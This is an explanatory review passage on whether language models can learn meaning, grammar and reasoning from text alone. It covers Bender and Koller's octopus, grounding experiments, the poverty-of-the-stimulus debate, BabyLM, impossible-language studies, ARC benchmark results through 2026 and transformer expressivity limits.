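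*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a short paper for university teachers, offers an explanation for why the arithmetic prediction failed. It compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could not touch the planets or change their paths. Many theories fitted the astronomers' observations, so they needed a preference for simple theories to choose between them. An octopus with the same preference might work out addition, since addition explains the sums in the messages much more simply than a long list of coincidences does. Guerzhoy concludes that Bender and Koller did not sufficiently allow for inductive bias such as this. The explanation works well for arithmetic, because text contains almost everything there is to know about sums, but it is less convincing for coconuts, because a lot of what people know about them never gets written down.

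### How much has to come from outside the text?

Michael agreed that text alone leaves something out, but asked how much. In his version of the story, the octopus has learned where every color word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but does not know what any of these scales refers to. The octopus then swims ashore, and A shows him examples of light, dark, warm and so on. He can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it to him. Michael's view is that the octopus learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land".

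If that is right, the useful question is how small the contribution from outside the text can be. Michael called this contribution a toehold and thought it might be quite small. Bender herself said in a conference chat that a toehold combined with the patterns in language could in principle take a learner "a long ways". This is a large concession, because it means text could supply most of the structure of meaning, provided something else connects that structure to the world.

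Michael also argued that the early failures were weak evidence, because training a model to continue web text doesn't specifically teach it to write what is true. Given "A robin is not a ___", Google's BERT ranked "robin" first and "bird" second. It may have failed to understand "not", but a likely next word can also make a sentence false, since people write "pigs fly" more readily than "pigs walk". The model might have had the knowledge but needed a different prompt to use it, as later happened with the SCAN commands.

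He did not think the critics had won, though. He read Bender and Koller as claiming only that the octopus would fail some test, and no number of passed tests can refute that. He also agreed with them that how people use a model matters. A model stores true facts alongside common beliefs and things newspapers report, without necessarily keeping them apart, and its users usually want only the facts.

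### What perfect clues could teach

Programmers often write assertions, lines such as "assert x == 3" that check whether two expressions have the same value. They expect these assertions to hold, so a model must learn what f does to predict what follows "f(2) ==". Ordinary sentences can give similar clues. A reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" learns that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

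In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues worked out what an ideal learner could get from such clues. Their learner can check any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but it never receives the value itself. It succeeds if its representations of expressions always show which ones are equal.

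The learner can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one that equals "2+6". It reaches the same string if it starts from "4+4" or "9−1", so that string can serve as a label for all of them. The learner can therefore sort every expression correctly by value without knowing what eight is.

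The task can become impossible if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. M could still be either 1,001 or infinite. Trying n = 1,001 would distinguish these two cases, but however many numbers the learner tries, M could be infinite or just larger than all of them. Merrill and colleagues suspected that something similar holds for natural language, where what words like "she" refer to changes all the time, but they did not prove it.

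The proof is correct but has little bearing on the octopus. It requires the learner to make no mistakes in any context, however long. Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. A person who watched the programs run would also get a finite list of answers and could not rule out a larger M. So the obstacle is learning from a finite number of examples, which people have to do too.

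A newer theorem concerns what speakers intend. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, which covers everything else that speaker and listener share:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, for someone who has only the words. The right side splits this into the part that remains even in context and the part that context removes. Mandarin speakers can leave out pronouns, so "have chewing gum?" might be about "you" or "she". If both are equally likely, the words alone leave one bit of uncertainty. If the situation makes the answer obvious, context removes all of it, and the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1. Someone with only the words would be right half the time, no matter how clever they were.

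Cheng and Cotterell proved a general limit of this kind and tested it on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which omit a pronoun. They calculated a maximum accuracy of about 93% for identifying the pronoun. A simple rule that gives the pronoun if the line contains one and otherwise guesses "I" was 85% accurate, and six language models with up to 14 billion parameters did not do much better.

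This supports Bender and Koller's view that words alone often do not settle what a speaker intends. But a person given a single subtitle without the episode would face the same limit, and it also applied to the three of the six models that had trained on images. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and a language model usually receives plenty of that as text. Their theorem limits what anyone can get from an isolated sentence, but not what a system can learn about a language from a large collection of text.

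### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the DeepMind researcher Felix Hill challenge Bender and Koller's starting point, arguing that a word's meaning does not come mainly from what it refers to. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no obvious referents, yet people understand both. "Postage stamp" does refer to things, but a country could issue stamps made of glass, or bigger than a house, and people would still recognize them as stamps. They would be stamps because people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered.

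According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relationships to other concepts. Reference is one part of a concept's role, and some concepts refer to nothing. A model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has therefore learned some of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach these relationships because people's concepts produced the text. Similarly, a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

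Piantadosi and Hill also responded to a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Most of the paper is about the problems with large models, including the energy they use and the prejudices in their training text. But it became famous for the term in its title, which describes a language model as a system that strings together pieces of text according to their probabilities, without any reference to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the training task does not reveal what a model has learned. They argue that, unlike a parrot, which repeats sounds, a language model has structured internal states that affect what it writes, and that researchers have to examine those states before they can say what is missing.

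Bender and Koller had anticipated part of this. They accepted that a network might learn relationships between words, but compared these to a deeper kind of syntax, which still would not connect language to anything else. Piantadosi and Hill's theory cannot settle whether that connection is essential. But it does imply that the relationships inside a text-only model should resemble those between things in the world, which researchers can check.

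### Colors, places and a board game

Color is a good test because the octopus has never encountered it. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared two arrangements of color words. One came from the internal vectors of language models trained on text, and the other from a color space in which the distance between two colors reflects how different they look to people. The arrangements corresponded significantly, though less well for cool colors than for warm ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then showed that large models needed only a few grounded examples to match their color words to actual colors. This is close to what Michael had imagined for the octopus on the beach.

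Other researchers have found similar structure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from a language model's internal states. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes mappings from language models' word vectors to image models' vectors that are accurate enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. These results make learning from the unmatched photos in Bender and Koller's thought experiment look less hopeless. If the vectors for words and pictures are arranged in nearly the same way, a few matched pairs might be enough to connect the rest.

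The clearest experiment used the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second, much smaller network to work out the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity. This second network was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when it was given the activity of an untrained transformer. They also changed the trained transformer's internal activity to represent a different board. The transformer then predicted legal moves for the new board, so it was using this information and not just storing it.

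So training on sequences of symbols can produce a model of the situation the symbols describe. This refutes the idea that a next-word predictor can only learn which words go together. But Othello is a very favorable case. A list of moves determines the board completely, which no collection of text does for the world, and Li and colleagues could generate millions of games.

### Where text falls short

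The largest comparison between models and people found gaps where Harnad would have expected them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used existing human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not directly concern the senses. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, including awareness of the inside of the body. Five measured how much they experience it through actions of the foot, hand, mouth, head or torso. Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions that people had received, then checked whether a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings about as well as people's ratings matched each other.

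| Scales | Comparisons in which a model matched people | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor | 16 | 28 |
| Senses | 4 | 24 |
| Movement | 2 | 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the matches on senses and movement. The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, had none.

GPT-4 had also trained on images, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 was generally larger on scales more closely related to vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for sight and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easily people can imagine a thing.

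Images probably helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI made many other changes between the two models. GPT-4 also matched people on taste, and human ratings for taste have almost no correlation with those for sight. Gemini, the fourth model, had also trained on images but did not match people on any scale for the senses or movement. Some of the gap may also come from how models use the rating scale. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a later study by Wu and colleagues found that training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other ratings.

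Newer models still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments by having 21 models list properties of abstract concepts. People tend to mention feelings, bodily states and social situations, and the gap between models and people was large and consistent. But there was evidence that Google's Gemma models have internal features for these kinds of experience, so a model may represent an association that it doesn't mention unprompted.

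These real differences in how models represent words are good evidence against the claim that text alone gives a system everything people know about a flower, but they do not show that the models misuse the word. A poor estimate of how much people experience "flower" with their torso would rarely matter in a conversation.

### Training on images and action

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained solely on form. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photos, or from data about whether a conversation succeeded. Cheng and Cotterell consider Bender and Koller's skepticism partly prescient, because the most capable models are no longer trained on text alone. Developers did add other kinds of data, but this does not show that they needed it to get beyond GPT-3's limits. They add images partly because users want to ask about images.

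Captioned pictures give a model examples of what words refer to, which the octopus lacked when he had to pick out a coconut. But they do not necessarily give it human-like grounding. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* notes that much is still unknown about how such models combine words with pictures, and whether they do so as people are thought to.

Systems can also learn by acting. Michael pointed out that an observer may mistake a correlation for a cause, and usually has to intervene to find out. The octopus could only listen. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message can test its guesses. It also receives the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller left out of their Java example. Human feedback on whether a reply did what the user wanted gives a model some evidence about intent. For systems trained in all these ways, the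 octopus argument no longer gives a reason to expect failure.

### Reference and understanding

The argument about meaning continued after the predictions failed. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), the most commonly accepted view is that text-only models fail the symbol grounding problem. However, researchers in a 2022 survey were about evenly divided on whether such models could ever understand language. In *Language writ large*, Harnad still holds that language models completely lack the sensory grounding that connects people's words to things. He suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints inherent in language at a large scale.

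Much of the remaining dispute concerns what it takes to refer to something. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that a model trained on text cannot intend to refer to a coconut. But people can refer to things they have never encountered. Someone who has only read about Napoleon can still talk about him, because they learned the name from other people, whose use of it traces back to him. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists, among the replies to skeptics, that a model could inherit reference from a linguistic community in this way. A skeptic can answer that a person who reads about Napoleon already has other words that connect to the world, whereas a model trained only on text has none.

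Structure alone probably can't close this gap. Different sets of things can share the same pattern of relationships, so even if an octopus's color words formed the right pattern, there might be nothing to make them refer to colors rather than, say, a similarly arranged set of sounds. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that models get around the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded, without acquiring any grounding of their own. If so, they should do well where people have written enough accurate text, and less well elsewhere.

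Others think the answer depends on the kind of meaning. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that if meaning is only reference, models lack meaning unless they acquire reference indirectly, but that they may have something like sense.

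In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick proposed making the question more empirical by comparing the concepts of text-only systems with those of grounded ones. If researchers find no measurable difference, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question at hand. Sensory words do show measurable differences. For arithmetic and many ordinary conversations, there may be no differences that matter. In those cases, a skeptic can still deny that the model understands while expecting it to give the right answer.

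## Does learning language require built-in structure?

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on, and many linguists and cognitive scientists concluded that children start out with structure that a general-purpose network lacks. People who predicted on these grounds that networks would fall short could have meant that a network would never learn a given skill, however much data it had, or that it would need much more data than a child does. A bigger model trained on more text can refute the first claim but not the second.

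### The poverty of the stimulus

English speakers turn "The dog is barking" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears many such questions could infer a rule about word order (move the first "is") or a rule about structure (move the "is" of the main clause). Both rules give "Is the dog barking?", but they give different questions for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The word-order rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which is ungrammatical.

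Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear the longer questions that would tell the two rules apart, yet they all adopt the structural rule. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to ask questions of this kind. The children made plenty of mistakes, but not the one that the word-order rule predicts. Chomsky's argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, runs as follows:

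1. What children hear is compatible with more than one rule.
2. They settle on the same rule anyway.
3. So something in the child favors that rule.
4. That something is innate knowledge specific to language, which Chomsky calls universal grammar.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed the first step in 2002 because they found the supposedly missing sentences in ordinary text. The fourth step is weaker still, because a general preference for grouping things into nested units, which need not have anything to do with language, would also favor the structural rule. The argument also doesn't limit what a learner could do with thousands of times more text, which would contain many of the longer questions. A linguist who predicted a plateau also had to believe that a network would favor the word-order rule regardless of how much text it was trained on.

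### Objects, agents and causes

In "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman extended the argument from grammar to thinking in general. Infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another (intuitive physics), and they treat people as agents with goals (intuitive psychology). Lake and colleagues thought machines needed something like these abilities. They also argued that people learn by building causal models of how things work, which they can reuse when the task changes, while the networks of the day mostly recognized patterns.

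Their example was the Atari game Frostbite. A DeepMind network practiced it for about 924 hours and reached less than a tenth of what a professional game tester scored after two hours. Later versions came close to the tester's score but needed hundreds of hours of practice. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would need retraining.

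Lake and colleagues took no position on whether these abilities have to be innate. Their argument implied that a scaled-up pattern recognizer would need a lot of data and be brittle, but it left open whether training could produce a causal model. In 2021 EfficientZero matched the median human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, although it was still poor at Frostbite. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which supports their emphasis on models, but its designers did not have to build in what those models contained.

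### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted to change what researchers measured. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full definition uses the mathematics of program length, but a simplified version is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing / (priors + experience)]

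Priors are what a system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of priors and reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. The ratio of skill to priors plus experience is 1/20 for the first and 1/1,000 for the second, so by this measure the first is fifty times more intelligent at that task.

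On this definition, a high score shows little about intelligence if a developer achieved it by adding training data. According to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Chollet thought scale could solve the benchmarks of 2019 without real understanding. He therefore had no reason to expect scaled models to stop setting records, but he did expect them to fail at simple tasks unlike anything in their training. He published a set of such tasks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), so that anyone could test this prediction.

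### How many words?

Recordings made in American homes suggest that adults speak about 12,300 words a day around a young child, or 4.5 million a year. Researchers often use a more generous estimate, 100 million words by age thirteen, as a ceiling. Most leading laboratories no longer publish the size of their training sets, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The table uses an assumed ratio of three words to four tokens.

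| Learner | Words | Compared with 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged 5 | 22 million | about a fifth |
| Child aged 13, generous estimate | 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 2,250 times |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion | 270,000 times |

A child who heard ten million words a year would need 2.7 million years to hear as many as Qwen3 was trained on. This gap has grown more than a hundredfold since GPT-3. But it is a poor measure of how much text grammar requires, because Qwen3's training set covers 119 languages, chemistry and computer code, far more than a five-year-old learns. Children also get much more than words, since they can point at things and get answers. In 2021, Yian Zhang and colleagues trained models on different amounts of text and found that 10 to 100 million words were enough for most of the grammatical features they tested, while common-sense knowledge took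 billions.

### Grammar in trained models

Researchers began testing networks' grammar well before GPT-3. They checked, for example, whether a network would choose "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with "keys" and not the nearer "cabinet". By 2018, recurrent networks often got such sentences right, even when Kristina Gulordava and colleagues swapped in words that made the sentences meaningless, so only the grammar could help. BLiMP, a test that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, covers 67 kinds of contrast, with pairs such as "Nobody here has ever complained" and the ungrammatical "Everybody here has ever complained". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2 chose correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 89% for people and 50% for guessing.

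Chatbots now write long passages of grammatical English, so the claim that a network without universal grammar could never learn to do this is false. The claim that it would need more data than a child gets has held up better. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on under ten million words of transcribed speech to children, then tested them on questions like the one about the hungry dog. The networks leaned toward the word-order rule. Earlier, Aaron Mueller and colleagues had taken models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and taught them to form questions using only ambiguous examples. Those models tended to generalize by structure. Networks can therefore acquire the preference that Chomsky thought children must be born with, but the ones that did so in these studies needed more language than a small child hears.

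### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM Challenge has tested since 2023 how far better methods can close that gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit training to 10 million or 100 million words. The first year's winners used a modified version of BERT and scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams gave their models easy text before hard text, as parents might with a child, but this mostly failed.

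These results weaken the claim about data, at least for the kind of grammar that minimal pairs can test, but they don't refute it. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first contest resembled what a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. Entrants could also train a model on the same text repeatedly, and in 2024 the teams that used more computation generally did better. The contest has since limited the number of passes. It also tested only English until Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. No BabyLM model can hold a conversation like a thirteen-year-old who has learned a language from 100 million words.

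### Impossible languages

Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull made a different objection in *The New York Times* in March 2023. They argued that universal grammar limits the languages people can learn, whereas programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language might form negatives by inserting a word at a position found by counting, which no known language does.

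Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by altering a 100-million-word English training set. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words of each sentence, and in another they moved the marker for a verb's ending to four words after the verb. They trained small GPT-2 models on the original and each altered version, then compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The models learned ordinary English best. The differences were large for random shuffling and much smaller for some of the subtler changes.

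Perplexity can be misleading here because some alterations make the text harder for any learner to predict. Five different words can come in 120 orders, so shuffling them at random adds up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of uncertainty per sentence, which no learner can remove. Reversing the words adds no uncertainty. The probability of "dogs bark" is P(dogs) × P(bark | dogs), which equals P(bark) × P(dogs | bark), so an ideal learner would predict the reversed text just as well. Perplexity therefore gives a clean test of a learner's biases only when the alteration can be undone, as reversal can.

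*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) defends Chomsky on similar grounds. It argues that a language that shuffles every sentence differently is more like many languages than one, and that the models had learned several of the other impossible languages easily. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that only the altered version separates the verb ending from its verb, so the models may have had trouble with distance rather than counting. A fair comparison would need a language that places the ending by a rule about phrases.

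Tests since then have disagreed. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 when negation depended on whether a word count was odd or even, and 1.81 for reversed text, but it used only one training run for each. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the comparison to several languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. Yang and colleagues also tested many languages. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), they found that GPT-2 tended to learn the real languages better but did not always separate them from the impossible ones.

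"Equal facility" was therefore probably an overstatement, though for many alterations it is not far off. All these experiments used models of roughly GPT-2's design and size, so the results may not apply to larger ones. Whether models can learn impossible languages hardly matters to the question of scaling, because a system that could learn all of them would be no worse at English, even though it would be a bad theory of how children learn. The same article came closer to a forecast when it said such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to others, but current chatbots read the sentence correctly.

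### Training a bias into a network

Even if networks need better biases to learn from little data, people don't necessarily have to build symbols into the networks. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths published a way to put a chosen bias into an ordinary recurrent network. They started with a symbolic model that favors languages with short descriptions, where the descriptions are built from operations such as joining and repeating. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They used this bias to generate many artificial languages and trained the network on them one at a time. After each language, they adjusted the network's initial parameters so that it would learn the next one faster.

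The resulting network could learn a new artificial language from a handful of examples, about as well as the symbolic model and far more quickly. Unlike the symbolic model, it could also train on millions of words of English. It did only slightly better on English than the same network without the special preparation, probably because biases matter most when data is scarce. Lake and Baroni had used the same general approach, learning from many small tasks, to make a network more systematic. In both cases the structure came from training tasks that people had designed, so a nativist can fairly say that they built it in, although the network's architecture stayed the same.

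### The biases that transformers already have

Like any other learner, the transformer has inductive biases, which come from the attention mechanism, the way training adjusts the parameters, and their initial values. Defenders of scaling sometimes describe it as a blank slate, which gives its success more weight against nativism than it deserves. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that these biases dominate the result when the model learns from a child-sized amount of text. A BabyLM model that learns good grammar is therefore evidence that the transformer's biases suit language fairly well, not that a learner could do without any.

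In 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues trained small transformers on questions that fit both a word-order rule and a structural rule, and continued long after the models had fitted the training examples. Some of the models eventually switched from the word-order rule to the structural one without receiving any new data. Something about the network and its training favored structure, though nobody had designed it to do so. But engineers chose the transformer partly because it worked well on language, so that choice may have built in a little knowledge of language.

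This defends the first three steps of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus but not the fourth. Transformers also work well on images and protein sequences, so whatever biases they have are not specific to language. Their success with language doesn't settle whether children have built-in knowledge of language, but it removes the reason for thinking that a machine must have it too. This agrees with Rich Sutton's claim in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods work best in the end.

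### ARC from 2019 to 2026

Chollet's ARC has tested the need for built-in structure for longer than any of these experiments. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge a solver needs is what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple geometry and counting. The puzzles therefore draw on much the same abilities that Lake and colleagues thought machines lacked.

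For five years, scaling barely improved scores on ARC-AGI. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet's analysis for ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test. The best score by any method was about 34% in early 2024, although, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes, developers had scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. The early leaders used no language model, and their programs instead tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

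*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's latest version, credits the next jump to test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters on each puzzle's own examples before answering. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet thought it was searching through possible chains of thought for one that solved the puzzle. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough, and wrote that training bigger versions of the same model on more data "is not enough". OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public puzzle set, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

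ARC Prize released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Solving them takes several steps that depend on one another, and Chollet expected that o3 might score under 30%. ARC Prize (2025) attributes much of that year's progress to refinement loops, which propose an answer, check it against the examples and revise it. Most of the later scores in the table come from Vahdati and colleagues, and the last comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

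| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per task | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | not given | search over hand-written operations |
| 2024 | Open-source contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | not given | test-time training |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 | chains of thought |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, more computation | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 | chains of thought, 1,024 samples |
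| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-1 | 93.0% | $1.88 | reasoning model |
| 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 | artificial puzzles, test-time training |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | about $30 | refinement loop |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 | reasoning model |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | not given | reasoning model |

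ARC Prize often gives the human score as 100%, which means that a panel of people could solve every puzzle between them. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. There is still a worry that models may have seen material from both sets of puzzles in training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to the correct ARC colors for the numbers. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

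ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, made that kind of preparation less useful. It consists of small games with no instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The private games differ deliberately from the public ones. If a strong human player completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that completes a level in twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. The test stops an AI at about five times the human number, where completing the level would still earn about 4%. The highest launch score was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%, so the models failed most levels rather than finishing them slowly.

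By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The standard conditions are useful for comparing models, but the higher score is the better comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. The higher-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers had received less than $20.

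ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could win the games. But with its reasoning preserved, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By late 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the same kind of software and 70.3% without it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score under standard conditions of 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, and a score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 by a contest entry that runs offline. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas.

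Chollet was right that pretraining alone would not solve his puzzles, at least at any scale that developers tried. But other systems solved them through further training and more computation on each problem. Nobody wrote the concept of an object into Astra. The clearest test of built-in structure is the solver in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, which has built-in core knowledge and no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 contest winner. Adding it to that winner's system raised the combined score to 31.53%. Built-in structure saved a great deal of money here, but the solver scored far below the large models.

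Whether Astra is also intelligent by Chollet's 2019 definition depends on what is included in its priors and experience. Within a game, it needed less experience than most people. But the definition also counts whatever Astra learned from its training data, as priors or as experience, to the extent that it helps with the games. By that count, people may still be far more efficient. However, they also start with years of experience and whatever evolution gave them, and nobody knows how to measure those on the same scale as a training set.

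## Can a next-word predictor learn to reason?

The reasoning models that solved Chollet's puzzles write out long chains of thought before they answer. Earlier models usually answered at once, and there were mathematical reasons to expect this to limit their reasoning. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). In many problems each step depends on the result of the last one, and a long problem can have far more steps than the network has layers.

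### What one pass can compute

The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, chose it partly because evaluating nested negations ("it is not true that it is not true that…") is the same problem.

Hahn first considered hard attention, in which each attention head, the part of a layer that selects relevant tokens, uses only the highest-scoring position. An adversary can set a small share of the bits so that the first layer's heads select them whatever the remaining bits are. Repeating this for each layer leaves the output dependent on a limited number of bits, however long the string is. The adversary can then flip a bit outside that group, which changes the parity but not the network's answer. A similar proof shows that such a network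 can't check whether brackets match in strings of arbitrary length.

Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average of all the bits, so each bit has less influence as the string gets longer. If 1,000 bits are weighted equally, flipping one moves the average by only 0.001. Hahn showed that, under certain assumptions, the network's confidence in its answer falls toward 50% as the strings get longer.

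Transformers were already handling language well in practice, and he did not predict that they would fail at it. He suggested that a model too weak for these formal problems could still approximate natural language. A skeptic could forecast failure from his theorems only by also assuming that reasoning requires solving long problems of this kind in a single pass.

Parity turned out to be possible even then. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that recognizes it perfectly. They also used layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network, to make its answers as confident as they liked. But Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that training tends to miss the parameter settings that compute functions like parity, because those settings are isolated points.

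Later proofs described the limits of a single pass more exactly by comparing transformers to circuits made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1). TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, under realistic assumptions about its numerical precision.

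Parity is in TC⁰ because a circuit can test in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. The string 1011 passes the first three tests and fails the fourth, so it has three 1s, an odd number. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is probably not in TC⁰, because each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. This is unproven, since nobody has even shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed that question as open in August 2026.

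### How writing the steps down helps

Parity becomes easy for a model that writes the running parity after each bit. For 1011, it would write:

| Next bit | Parity so far | Parity the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | odd |
| 0 | odd | odd |
| 1 | odd | even |
| 1 | even | odd |

Each line depends only on the next bit and the last word written, so a longer string needs more lines, but each line is no harder to write. The network also takes each written word back as input, so the computation passes through all the layers again at every step. The same method works for the cups if the model writes down their arrangement after each swap.

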